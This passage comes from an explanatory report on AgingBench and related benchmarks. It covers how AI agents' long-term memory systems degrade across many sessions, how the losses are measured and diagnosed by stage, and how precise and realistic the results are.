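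At each checkpoint, the software freezes the store and asks about 23 questions, which cover a fixed sample of eight facts and everything from the other groups. An agent with a search tool may search up to five times per question. If the agent uses a summary or notebook instead, the software includes the full text in the prompt.

Freezing memory matters because each test question is itself a conversation, so ten rounds of 23 questions would otherwise add 230 short conversations to a history of 50 sessions. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows what such additions could do. The experiment gave four memory systems an old claim and compared three treatments: leaving the claim unused, retrieving it six times, and retrieving it six times while writing a new entry after each retrieval. Retrieval alone left the claim's share of the search results essentially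 unchanged. Writing new entries raised that share sharply in all four systems, and old answers reappeared even after a verified correction. The share stayed nearly flat during 30 further read-only queries.

Read-only questions can therefore measure these systems' memories without disturbing them much. MemoryOS is an exception among the systems in AgingBench because retrieval changes its stored state, so Zhu and colleagues question a copy. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tests where memory systems fail, also keeps questions out of the store so that the order of the questions makes no difference.

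The agent must answer with only a name or a number, so a program can score the answer by rule. The program ignores capitalization and punctuation and accepts the correct value with up to two extra words, but counts must match exactly. It distinguishes wrong answers that name a competitor from those that amount to "unknown".

The program also checks whether the correct value still occurs anywhere in the store. This check can be too generous, because a value can remain after the notes no longer show what it refers to. In one run, a notebook listed the user's favorite cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence, as a preferred shop. From session 12 on, the agent named a neighbor's brand instead, because only the neighbor's note mentioned cosmetics. The program still counted the fact as present because VelvetEssence was in the notebook.

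### Checks on the questions

Generated questions can be faulty. For example, a message about a friend's favorite restaurant might read as the user's own preference, and an agent that named that restaurant would be unfairly marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues ran several checks for such faults on the 116 histories of 50 sessions, which contain 3,131 questions.

No correct value appeared outside the messages meant to contain it. GPT-6 Sol, a strong model, then answered questions with the whole history in its prompt and scored 99.0%. Its lowest score in any of the six settings was 98.3%. The history therefore almost always contains enough information to answer, so a much lower score must come from the memory system or a weaker answering model.

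GPT-6 Sol also judged whether a careful reader would give exactly the expected answer. It flagged 100 of 2,667 questions, or 3.7%, as ambiguous, malformed, weakly supported or keyed to the wrong answer. The rate ranged from 2.0% for the project manager's assistant to 6.7% for the researcher's. A strong model can still give the expected answer to a flagged question, so the 3.7% rate is compatible with the 99.0% score. In a separate check of the scoring, 0.26% of all answers were correct but marked wrong, and 0.04% were wrong but marked correct.

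Questions that are unclear from the start lower accuracy at every checkpoint, so they have little effect on the measured decline. But a question that becomes unclear only when a rival appears would cause a drop that looks like interference aging. The audit suggests that there are few such questions, but the same model did the audit and set the 99.0% ceiling, so it may have missed the same faults both times.

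### What the design holds constant

Most of the confounders in production traces have a direct counterpart in AgingBench's design.

| Problem in a production trace | What AgingBench does |
|---|---|
| Users learn, and repeat facts that the agent has forgotten | The generator fixes the user's messages in advance |
| Users bring different or harder tasks | The software asks the same questions at every checkpoint |
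| Dissatisfied users leave | Every history runs to its last session |
| Operators update models and prompts | Model, prompts and software stay the same, except in the maintenance test |
| Graders change, or miss plausible errors | A fixed rule compares each answer with a known one |
| Every conversation, including a test, can change the memory | The software freezes the store before it asks |
| A wrong answer about a changed value may have nothing to do with the change | Control questions ask about values that never changed |
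| Several pressures on memory grow together | Some experiments change one setting and keep the rest |
| A model replacement coincides with a gradual decline | A paired run uses the same history without the replacement |

The control questions help distinguish between two explanations for a wrong answer. If an agent names an old coworking space at session 200, it may have failed to handle the updates, or it may have trouble with anything it learned long ago. If it still names the nutritionist correctly, the second explanation becomes less likely.

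Even in a scripted history, the number of rivals, the number of revisions and the amount of text that a summary must compress all grow as sessions accumulate, so an aging curve alone can't show which of these matters. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed one setting at a time. In one group of experiments, they kept the length at 200 sessions and varied the number of versions of each changing value from 6 to 30. The same values appear in each variant, so one can compare answers to the same question with few revisions and with many. Other experiments varied the number of items to count or the length of the chains.

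The fixed script also gives every memory system the same user messages. *AMemGym*, an earlier test that also repeats its questions as the history grows, instead has a model play the user and respond to what the assistant says. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) argue that a script cannot capture the consequences of the assistant's replies. Their approach fixes only the messages that reveal the user's situation, so two assistants can end up with different conversations, which may explain part of the difference in their scores. The correct answers in *AMemGym* can also change from one period to the next, so a falling score can mean that the assistant lost old information or that it missed an update. AgingBench tests these two failures with separate questions.

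In AgingBench's main experiments, the same model writes the memory and answers the questions, so replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna changes both steps at once. Because the software archives the memory store at every checkpoint, researchers can test answering separately by having another model answer from the same stores.

### The four losses

For each mechanism, AgingBench calculates a loss on each history and reports the average. Let $F$ be the sampled facts, $c_1$ the first checkpoint (session 8) and $c_K$ the last (session 50). Let $\text{in}_f(c)$ be 1 if the value of fact $f$ occurs in the memory at checkpoint $c$, and 0 otherwise.

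The compression loss is the share of facts whose values are no longer in memory at the end:

$$L_{\text{compression}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{in}_f(c_K)$$

If six of eight values remain, the loss is 25%. That loss includes facts the system never saved and facts it saved but later dropped.

The interference loss is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory:

$$L_{\text{interference}} = \text{Acc}(c_1) - \text{Acc}(c_K)$$

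Here $\text{Acc}(c)$ is the accuracy on the facts for which $\text{in}_f(c) = 1$. All facts appear within the first eight sessions, so the memory at session 8 is the reference memory.

This formula can mislead because the facts that survive to session 50 may not be representative of those in memory at session 8. Suppose all eight facts are in memory at session 8 and the agent answers six correctly, or 75%. The memory then drops the two facts that the agent already got wrong, and the agent answers four of the remaining six correctly, or 67%. The measured loss is 8 points, but accuracy on those six facts has fallen from 100% to 67%, a loss of 33 points. This is survivorship bias, as when dissatisfied users leave a product, and it can occur only in systems that lose facts. Comparing the same surviving facts at both checkpoints would avoid it.

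The revision loss is the share of changing values for which the agent gives a version other than the current one. If $V$ is the set of changing values,

$$L_{\text{revision}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \text{stale}_v(c_K),$$

where $\text{stale}_v(c_K)$ is 1 if the final answer names another version and 0 otherwise. An agent that replies "unknown" has also failed, but the failure does not count as revision. A low revision loss may therefore mean that a system keeps its values up to date or that it has forgotten them entirely.

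The maintenance test replaces the model that writes the memory at session 30 and carries over the existing store. A paired control run processes the same history without the replacement. The loss is

$$L_{\text{maintenance}} = \frac{1}{|F_1|}\sum_{f \in F_1}\left(\text{in}^{\text{control}}_f(c_K) - \text{in}^{\text{event}}_f(c_K)\right),$$

where $F_1$ is the set of facts in memory at session 8. A negative result means that the memory kept more facts with the replacement than without it.

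The control run improves on the first version of AgingBench. That version's *Reference & methodology* notes that damage from maintenance looks like any other writing error, because both leave facts missing from the store. It separated the two by looking for a sudden jump around the maintenance event. Suppose a memory holds eight facts at session 8, seven at session 30, before the model is replaced, and four at session 50, when the run ends. Comparing only the last two counts, we would attribute all three lost facts to the new model. If the control run, without the replacement, ends with six facts, one of the three would have disappeared anyway, so the maintenance loss is two facts out of eight, or 25%.

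Paired runs still contain noise. In *MemDoctor*, a study of assistants that remember text and images, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in stored records and replayed the rest of the conversation. For comparison, they also replayed it after only reordering the sentences in the same records, because any change to a model's input can change its later answers. After the planted errors, the assistants gave 267 wrong answers. Restoring the lost fact corrected 209 of them, while three stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, were chance changes or also occurred after the reordering, so they were unrelated to the planted errors.

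AgingBench's maintenance test does not include such a harmless change for comparison. After session 30, the two models word their notes differently, so a fact may survive in one run but not the other by chance. Averaging over many histories reduces the effect of chance, but the result for any one history is weak evidence. Another run with the original model and slightly reworded notes would show how large the chance differences are.

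### Replacing one stage at a time

The four losses describe how a memory declines. To find where a failure occurs, Zhu and colleagues repeat the same questions while replacing parts of the memory system with ideal versions. They compare three main conditions.

| Condition | What the agent can draw on |
|---|---|
| P1: the system as deployed | Whatever its own search returns from its own store |
| P2: perfect retrieval | All entries in its own store that contain the answer or a competing value |
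| P3: perfect evidence | All planted messages in the original history that state the answer or a competing value |

If a system has a search tool, the agent still searches under P2 and P3, but the tool returns this prepared material whatever the query. Nothing in the material marks the right answer. For a question about the user's library number, the agent also gets the uncle's number and has to work out which one is the user's.

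Under P2, the first version of AgingBench gave the agent only the facts that the question required. An agent that had already found both numbers and picked the uncle's would then have answered correctly, and AgingBench would have classified its error as a retrieval failure. In the revised version, the agent would probably pick the wrong number again, which suggests a failure at the use stage.

The accuracy under each condition gives three errors:

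$$R = \text{Acc}_{P2} - \text{Acc}_{P1}, \qquad W = \text{Acc}_{P3} - \text{Acc}_{P2}, \qquad U = 1 - \text{Acc}_{P3}$$

Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly as deployed, 75% with perfect retrieval and 97% with perfect evidence. The retrieval error $R$ is then 15 percentage points, the write error $W$ is 22 and the use error $U$ is 3. Together they account for the 40% of questions that the deployed agent got wrong.

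The use error is measured on short, clean evidence, so it is a lower bound for ordinary operation. In another condition, Zhu and colleagues mix the same evidence into the context the agent had under P1. With Mem0 at session 50, this raised the use error from 2% to 20%. A third condition supplies only the messages that state the right answer. If accuracy then rises from 97% to 99%, two of the three points of use error come from confusing the right answer with competing answers, and one comes from failing to use the right answer even without them.

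Running summaries and notebooks have no search step to replace, so the researchers skip P2 for them. The difference between P3 and P1 gives the combined write and retrieval errors. To separate the two, they count a failure as a write error if the correct value is missing from the memory text, and as a retrieval error if the value is there but the agent missed it.

Plain search over the raw exchanges is a check on the method. It stores every message unchanged, so its write error should be zero. A measured write error clearly above zero would suggest a fault in the test.

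### Why six systems answered StarlingBank

In the PennyTrack example, six of seven memory systems named StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank, though StarlingBank works with another person's app. The three conditions separate the retrieval failures from the writing failures.

| Memory system | Was ZephyrBank in view under P1? | First correct answer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (plain search) | Yes | P2 | Retrieval |
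| LightMem | Yes | P2 | Retrieval |
| MemoryOS | No | P2 | Retrieval |
| Mem0 | No | P3 | Writing |
| Summarize | No | P3 | Writing |
| Consolidating | No | P3 | Writing |
| Self-managed notebook | Yes | P1 | None |

Zhu and colleagues print three results from plain search. The highest-ranked of these was the message "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank." "It" was Alex's app, CoinWatch, but without the messages showing this, the sentence seemed to describe the user's own app. When P2 supplied the messages about both apps, the agent answered correctly. Someone who checked only whether ZephyrBank's name had reached the prompt would have blamed the model for misusing the name.

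Mem0 failed in a different way. Among its 373 entries, one named PennyTrack as the user's app, another recorded only that someone had asked where ZephyrBank was based, and a third kept the sentence about StarlingBank, still beginning with "it". Even with perfect retrieval of these entries, the agent answered StarlingBank, because they lacked the connection between ZephyrBank and PennyTrack that was in the original messages.

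Both summarizing systems had lost ZephyrBank. Summarize still mentioned PennyTrack but described the user as looking into CoinWatch, while Consolidating kept only Alex's app and its bank. The agent with the self-managed notebook had recorded both apps with their owners, and it answered correctly.

A better search would fix the answer for Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS. It would do nothing for the other three, which need to save different information in the first place. (Zhu and colleagues write that the failures lie at three different stages, but their own results name only these two.)

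### A candidate stage, not a unique cause

Zhu and colleagues caution that the diagnosis suggests a stage to repair but does not uniquely identify the cause. One reason is that they replace the stages in a fixed order. Suppose Mem0's search would have missed the link between PennyTrack and ZephyrBank even if Mem0 had saved it. The agent would still fail under P2 and succeed under P3, so the whole failure would count as a writing error. But repairing only the writing would not help, because the search would miss the new entry. If the researchers had replaced writing before retrieval, the same failure would have counted as a retrieval error.

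*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find faulty operations in memory systems, raises the same difficulty, noting that a failure may have several independent faults and that correcting an earlier step may not stop later ones from going wrong. Jiang and colleagues replaced the output of each stage with a correct one and checked whether the answer recovered. This traced 394 of 467 failures to a stage but left 73 unexplained.

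The rule for summaries and notebooks can also give a questionable result. In one case, the notebook recorded VelvetEssence, a cosmetics brand, as a store. The name remained in memory, so the rule would count the later wrong answer as a retrieval failure. Zhu and colleagues attribute the error to a writing failure, which seems right.

An ideal stage may lower accuracy. Perfect retrieval returns every competing value, including some that the agent's own search would have left out, and these may lead the model to a wrong answer. If accuracy drops, the retrieval error is negative and can't be read as a share of the failures. Zhu and colleagues report an anomaly when the 95% interval for an error lies entirely below zero.

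Even with these limits, replacing stages has an advantage over reading logs, because it tests whether a change restores the answer. Deng and colleagues had models diagnose 160 failures from detailed records of every memory operation, which is more than most production traces contain. Even though the models also received the correct answers, the highest accuracy any method reached was 54% for naming the type of error and 46% for finding the faulty operation.

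Inspecting the memory store directly can work much better when researchers know what it should contain. Garg and colleagues gave a model the expected facts, the full store and the search results, and asked it whether each failure occurred in storage, summarizing, retrieval or reasoning. Its classifications matched human labels 98.4% of the time. But when a fact is missing from the final store, researchers can't tell from the store alone whether the system garbled the fact and then saved nothing, or summarized it correctly and failed to save it. Garg and colleagues count such cases as storage errors by convention.

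## What have controlled tests found, and how precisely?

All ten memory systems in the revised AgingBench became less reliable between session 8 and session 50, but in different ways. Zhu and colleagues ran them in six settings with four GPT models and two small Claude models. The main experiments used histories of 50 sessions, and the tests that varied one pressure at a time used histories of 200.

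Two of the systems search stored text. Naive RAG does a plain search over the raw conversations, and HippoRAG 2 also uses a graph. Three others put their whole memory into the prompt. One uses a notebook that the model manages itself, Summarize uses a running summary, and Consolidating uses a summary that the model keeps consolidating. The other five (A-Mem, MemoryOS, LightMem, SimpleMem and Mem0) have a model extract or organize entries and then search them.

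### Ten systems and four kinds of loss

The table gives the average losses in percent, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with the much newer GPT-6 Luna. Compression is the percentage of facts missing from memory. Interference is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the facts still there. Revision is the percentage of answers that were outdated. Maintenance is the extra loss of early facts when the other GPT model took over the writing.

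| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | – |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 27 | 70 / 59 | 0 / 0 |
| A-Mem | 0 / 0 | 48 / 36 | 72 / 74 | 0 / 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0 / 0 | 35 / 22 | 87 / 85 | 0 / 0 |
| LightMem | 22 / 1 | 31 / 23 | 65 / 52 | 0 / 0 |
| SimpleMem | 8 / 0 | 29 / 11 | 43 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Mem0 | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 | −1 / 1 |
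| Self-managed notebook | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
| Summarize | 88 / 56 | 15 / 21 | 56 / 13 | −3 / 24 |
| Consolidating | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 | 7 / −1 |

No system has the smallest loss in every column. With GPT-6 Luna, the notebook has the least interference but loses 9% of the facts, while A-Mem keeps every fact but gives an outdated value three times out of four. SimpleMem comes close to being the best overall with that model, but not with GPT-4o-mini.

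Revision loss can also be low because the agent rarely gives any value it was told, outdated or current. With GPT-6 Luna, consolidating has the lowest revision loss, at 4%, but by session 50 the agent has lost 97% of the facts and answers only 2% of the fact questions correctly.

Retaining every fact did not keep Naive RAG accurate. With GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy fell from 95% at session 8 to 58% at session 50, although none of the facts had changed. Over those sessions, a growing number of similar messages could fill the few places in the search results.

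Wrong answers usually looked well formed. With GPT-4o-mini, MemoryOS and Mem0 gave an outdated version for 87% of the changed values, and an old coworking space sounds as plausible as the current one. After the notebook lost the user's favorite cosmetics brand, the agent named the neighbor's brand, said at two checkpoints that it didn't know, then named a colleague's brand and finally a college roommate's. An operator who counted only "I don't know" replies as failures would have seen an improvement between sessions 30 and 35, when the agent began to give wrong answers again.

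### How much depends on the model

The next table shows percent accuracy on the fixed facts at sessions 8 and 50. In the "full history" column, the model has no memory system and reads the whole history in its prompt.

| Model | Full history | Naive RAG | Self-managed notebook | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 8 | 95 → 58 | 48 → 19 | 52 → 7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97 → 32 | 96 → 44 | 45 → 18 | 39 → 4 |
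| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 → 79 | 98 → 62 | 93 → 88 | 78 → 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 → 94 | 99 → 62 | 90 → 87 | 49 → 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 → 97 | 98 → 69 | 97 → 92 | 91 → 8 |

When models read the full history, accuracy fell by 85 points for GPT-4o-mini, 6 for GPT-6 Luna and about zero for Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent doesn't summarize or search the history in this condition, so the fall reflects only how well a model finds a fact in a long prompt. A 50-session history has about 120,000 tokens, close to the most that GPT-4o-mini can read at once. Newer models have largely solved this problem at this length. But a 200-session history is almost four times as long, and an agent that rereads everything for each request becomes slow and expensive.

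The notebook improved just as much. The older models wrote poor notes from the start and then deleted many of them, while the three newer models lost only 3 to 5 points.

Newer models barely helped plain search. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna both lost 37 points of accuracy, and even Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 29, because a better reader can't use a message that the search didn't return. Repeated consolidation did even worse, with all five models ending below 10% accuracy regardless of their accuracy at session 8. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell the most, by 83 points, only because it started highest, so the size of a fall is a poor way to rank systems without their final accuracy.

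A decline measured with one model may therefore not predict much about the next one. GPT-6 Luna could be trusted to keep its own notes, but someone who had tested the notebook only with GPT-4o-mini would have concluded that agents can't.

### Values that the agent has to work out

Even a model that reads long histories well can fail when no single message contains the answer. Using the 200-session histories, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for the current version of a changing value, the previous version, and the number of versions so far. When the value had 30 versions and the full history was in the prompt, the model correctly gave the current version 83% of the time but the number of versions only 6% of the time.

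With Naive RAG, accuracy on the current and previous values fell once there were more versions than one search returns. Accuracy on the count was already poor with six versions. To count the user's coworking spaces, the agent has to find every message that announced a new one and leave out repeats and other people's spaces. A budget that the user has raised and lowered many times poses the same kind of problem.

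In the first version of AgingBench, Zhu and colleagues tested a repair for such cases. A small program kept running totals outside the text memory and showed them to the model in each session. Over 20 sessions with GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the tracked amounts fell from 221 to 166 with an ordinary summarizing prompt, and from 239 to 117 with a prompt that told the model to preserve exact figures. The test favored the program because the generator had labeled every change in a form the program could read. In real conversations, a model would first have to recognize the changes. The revised version does not include this experiment.

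### How precise the figures are

Most combinations of memory system and model have 18 histories, three for each setting, but those with Claude Haiku 4.5 have 12. Naive RAG with GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 37 points to interference, with a standard deviation of 19 points across its histories. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 46 points, so the decline is clear.

Its rank among the systems is less certain. HippoRAG 2 lost 30 points with a standard deviation of 16, and a gap of 7 points could easily be noise. With this much scatter, a test using 18 histories per system can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. All systems process the same histories, so comparing them history by history would probably be more precise, but the published standard deviations aren't enough to calculate this.

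Much of the scatter may come from the small number of questions. The interference figure uses eight facts per history, so one answer moves a history's accuracy by 12.5 points. Suppose that every fact has a 95% chance of a correct answer at session 8 and a 58% chance at session 50, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the fall would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{8} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{8}} \approx 0.19,$$

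the same as the observed one, even if all histories were equally hard. Under these assumptions, asking about twice as many facts in each history would help as much as doubling the number of histories.

The maintenance results are the least precise. When GPT-6 Luna took over a running summary from GPT-4o-mini, the average loss was −3 points, with a standard deviation of 41. The 95% interval runs from about −23 to +17 points, so the switch could have preserved a fifth of the early facts, lost a sixth of them, or had no effect. When GPT-4o-mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the average loss was 24 points, but the standard deviation was 50 and the interval just includes zero.

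Only the notebook results are clear. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, the notebook kept 21 points more of its early facts than in the control run (interval about 6 to 36). When GPT-4o-mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost an extra 18 points (interval about 6 to 30). The new model plausibly determines how many old notes survive, since GPT-4o-mini deletes many of them and GPT-6 Luna doesn't. Most operators replace a model with a newer one, which in this test preserved facts. The switch that lost facts resembles a move to a cheaper model.

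In most of the other systems, replacing the model changed nothing. These systems don't delete stored entries, and the user had stated every fact in the first eight sessions, long before the replacement, so the test can't show whether the new model would have missed facts the user mentioned later.

### What the revision left out

The first version, from May 2026, was broader but had much shorter histories. It covered seven settings and 14 models in about 400 runs, most with only 8 to 12 sessions. Its standard memory was a running summary, which it compared with a few simpler designs. The seventh setting tested the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands, which kept their own files. The revision has longer histories, ten memory systems and a control run for maintenance, but it drops the coding-agent setting and all the open-weight models.

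The revised AgingBench results don't update the earlier findings on coding agents, so they can't confirm or overturn them. Those findings came from the part of the benchmark closest to the agents that developers use every day. In every configuration, the agents' files scored higher for fidelity than their answers did for recall. The scores were 83% and 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and 85% and 15% for GPT-4o-mini in OpenHands. The agents did reopen their files, but they looked up more before correct answers than before wrong ones. Forcing Claude Opus 4.7 to reread its files closed its gap in recall, but the code it wrote still failed about as many tests.

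In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues also found that the wording of the summarizing prompt could change memory's half-life by a factor of about 4.5. Half-life here means the number of sessions until performance halves. One prompt asked for a brief paragraph, and the other told the model to keep every amount, date, name and version number word for word. The benefit of the second prompt varied by model. GPT-4o went from a half-life of 7.6 sessions to no measurable one, while the small model Qwen3-8B went from 6.2 to 5.9. The revised paper does not repeat this comparison.

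In early tests, larger models did not consistently keep better track of changing amounts, and Zhu and colleagues suggested that the cause was how memory represents such values. Some of the early measurements were very noisy. GPT-4o's average error, for example, was 227, with a standard deviation of 246. The early conclusion now needs qualifying because, in the revised results, a newer model reduced outdated answers from 87% to 35% with Mem0 and from 43% to 9% with SimpleMem, but made almost no difference with A-Mem or MemoryOS. It is better supported for values that the agent has to calculate, since GPT-6 Luna could rarely count versions even when it could see the whole history.

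### A test that was too small

In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a memory system becomes more useful as the history grows. Most of the team works for the company that makes ZifaMem, a memory system for AI companions. They preregistered the test, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data.

One controlled test used 48 questions from LongMemEval, each with three versions of its conversation history. All three versions included the sessions that contained the answer and differed only in the amount of unrelated conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered using either ZifaMem or only the most recent 32,000 tokens of conversation, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 5.

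| Median history length | Recent conversation only | ZifaMem | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,600 tokens | 4.27 | 3.97 | −0.30 | −0.76 to +0.17 |
| 62,900 tokens | 3.23 | 3.40 | +0.17 | −0.49 to +0.81 |
| 104,000 tokens | 3.43 | 3.55 | +0.12 | −0.66 to +0.89 |

The test did not support the main hypothesis that ZifaMem would be better at full length. Its advantage grew by 0.42 points from the shortest to the longest histories, but the interval for that change (−0.44 to +1.31) includes zero, so Fang and colleagues describe the growth as a direction rather than a finding.

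They estimate that about 150 questions per length would be enough to detect effects of the size they saw, from 0.1 to 0.4 points. That looks too low. The interval for the change implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 points per question. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.42 points, the required number is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 3.1}{0.42}\right)^2 \approx 430.$$

With 150 questions, the chance would be under 40%. A difference as small as the 0.12 points at full length would take more than 4,000 questions.

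Both conditions scored lower on the two longer histories than on the shortest, which fits AgingBench's results, but the causes differ. On the shortest histories, the most recent 32,000 tokens normally contained the whole conversation, while on the longer ones, cutting to that length could remove the answer. ZifaMem could still draw on every session, but its score fell by 0.42 points. The evidence for a steady decline is weak, because Fang and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for that fall and ZifaMem scored slightly lower at the middle length than at full length.

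Comparing systems at a single history length takes fewer questions than measuring how the gap between them changes with length, because measuring the change means comparing two noisy differences. In another experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues used 246 questions about users' preferences and scored each answer as right or wrong. ZifaMem and Mem0 were equal to within about 5 points, and a plain search beat ZifaMem by 11 points, with an interval of 6 to 16.

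### Where other tests agree

The broadest independent support comes from Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace: Probing What Final Accuracy Misses in Long-Term Memory*. (Deng and colleagues' *MemTrace* is a different work.) They tracked 835 items, most of them facts about 20 simulated users, across eight checkpoints, asking about the same facts repeatedly. All 13 systems they tested scored lower at the last two checkpoints than at the first two. The smallest drop was 9 points, for A-Mem, and the largest was 34, for Qwen3.5-35B with the history in its prompt. The best final score was only 37%, for HippoRAG 2, down from 57%.

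Forgetting may not be the only cause of these falls. Long and colleagues ask about a fact only after it has come up, so later checkpoints test facts that earlier ones could not. If those facts are harder, the average falls even when the agent remembers the old ones as well as before. AgingBench avoids this problem because the user states all the test facts in the first eight sessions.

GPT-5 Nano took both tests with the history in its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 32% in AgingBench and from 56% to 28% in Long and colleagues' test. The size of the decline differs partly because Long and colleagues also ask about past states and about how a fact has changed over time. All 13 systems scored lowest on the questions about change, both early and late. Qwen3.5-35B answered 49% of them correctly at first and 7% at the end, which resembles GPT-6 Luna's trouble with counting versions.

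The two tests seem to point to different causes of error. Long and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to use evidence they could have found. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple search reached the right session 279 times, yet 220 of those questions still had wrong answers. In AgingBench, by contrast, the StarlingBank errors came from retrieval and writing. Much of this difference may be a matter of definition, because Long and colleagues count evidence as reached if the search returns the session that contains it. When Naive RAG's search found ZephyrBank's name without the context it needed, for instance, AgingBench counted a failure of retrieval, but Long and colleagues' rule would count a failure to use evidence. When Long and colleagues supplied the exact evidence, systems answered 80% to 84% of such questions correctly, so better retrieval might have fixed many of these errors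 too.

According to Zhu and colleagues, *AMemGym* also found that performance fell over 11 to 21 periods of conversation, though that decline includes both forgetting and missed updates.

### Tests that do not measure decline

Two further tests measure memory across sessions but can't show whether it gets worse as sessions accumulate. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) gave coding agents 60 tasks of three sessions each. The last session required a detail from an earlier one, such as an exact marker that a reviewer wanted in every exported file, and hidden tests checked whether the agent's code included it. Because every task has three sessions, the results can't be compared across shorter and longer histories.

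The benefit of having a memory was easy to see in these results, but differences between memory systems were not. With three runs per task, one memory system passed 95 of 180 and another passed 89, a gap Singh could not distinguish from chance. In a later audit, agents with no memory passed 21 of 180, while those with a memory passed 82, 83 or 97, depending on which of three systems they used. The system that had first passed 95 passed 83 in the audit. That drop of 12 is twice the original gap between the two systems, although the audit followed its own protocol and was not an exact repeat.

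*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, which has much longer histories. Its ten simulated users have an average of 155 sessions in the weekly version, 615 in the monthly version and 1,991 in the quarterly version. Uddin and colleagues tested four models and six memory agents and found that both often reused information that was no longer valid. The memory agents brought only marginal improvements.

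Their score subtracts a penalty for outdated information:

$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(0,\; P - \lambda(1 - A)\bigr)$$

Here $P$ is the share of required current facts that the reply includes, $A$ is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and $\lambda$ is the share of criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a meal plan should reflect three current preferences and avoid one that the user has abandoned. A plan that follows all four, including the abandoned one, has $P = 1$, $A = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, so it scores 0.75. In AgingBench, where each answer is a single value, an outdated answer scores zero. The same memory could therefore score much higher in one test than in the other.

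Comparing Memora's three versions would not isolate the effect of a longer history either, because the questions also change. Answering a question takes information from an average of 5 earlier sessions in the weekly version, 17 in the monthly and 28 in the quarterly. The average number of updates and deletions behind each question also rises, from about 3 to 9 to 15. An agent could therefore score lower on the quarterly version than on the weekly one because the questions are harder, even if it remembered each fact equally well.

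## How faithful are generated histories to real use?

Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their generated histories capture how people behave in general. They call their generator "synthetic-yet-mechanism-faithful", which means that it reproduces the processes that cause failures without reproducing the full distribution of real use. Spelled out, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

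1. A memory failure depends on a known process, such as a search that returns only ten messages.
2. The test reproduces that process.
3. So the test shows whether a system fails and at which stage, though not how often users will meet the failure.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026), which introduces another generated test, similarly defends the approach by arguing that what matters is whether the design allows a controlled evaluation. It says that in real conversations nobody can observe which fact replaced which, or when an obligation expired. This is slightly overstated, because Behnam and colleagues recorded each fact stated by ten real users of a companion app, along with the messages that support it and the period over which it held. But their procedure discarded more than a third of the facts it first proposed, so the answer key for a real history is itself an estimate.

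### How well the premises hold

The first premise is best supported when ordinary software causes the failure. A program that cuts summaries at a word limit does so regardless of who wrote the text, and a search limited to ten messages leaves out the rest. In the 200-session histories, an agent with plain search gave the current version of a changing value correctly 97% of the time when the value had 6 versions and 96% when it had 10, but only 53% with 20 versions and 32% with 30. Because this drop comes from the search's limit, it should also occur in real conversations.

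The premise is weaker where a model makes the choice. Whether a model saves the 600-euro grocery budget, or deletes it in a later clean-up, may depend on the wording, how prominent the figure was and what else the user said that day. Generated text can reproduce this process only if it resembles real text in every respect that affects the model. Because nobody has a full list of these influences, only a comparison with real text can show whether it does.

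*AlpsBench* (2026), which tests models on 2,500 real dialogues between people and language models, provides some evidence for the second premise. Retrieval became substantially less accurate with large sets of distractors, and even the strongest models reached a plateau at updating memory. Interference and trouble with revisions therefore occur with real dialogues as well as generated ones, although this doesn't show that AgingBench applies them at a realistic strength.

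A test that uses generated histories can reveal failures under the tested conditions, but passing it shows only that the system withstood the pressures the test's designers thought of.

### Failures that nobody planted

In real conversations, agents sometimes use memory when they shouldn't. AgingBench cannot detect this failure because all of its questions require memory. Behnam and colleagues had a model answer 554 messages that needed nothing from the past. The model never brought up the past when the prompt contained no earlier messages, but it did so 61% of the time when the prompt contained ten, supplied regardless of relevance. In the diary trial by Sumida and colleagues, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's own average in the eight sessions where the companion recalled something at a bad moment. Eight sessions are too few for a firm conclusion.

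AgingBench plants facts and competitors, but not failures. In its tests, a notebook deleted 86 notes, and a summary pushed a skincare brand towards its end, which the software later cut. Nobody programmed these failures, so the test can reveal ways of failing that its designers didn't expect, but only under the pressures and types of question they chose. Field logs are better for discovering new kinds of failure, which researchers can then reproduce with a generator and measure.

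### Competition that is denser than in life

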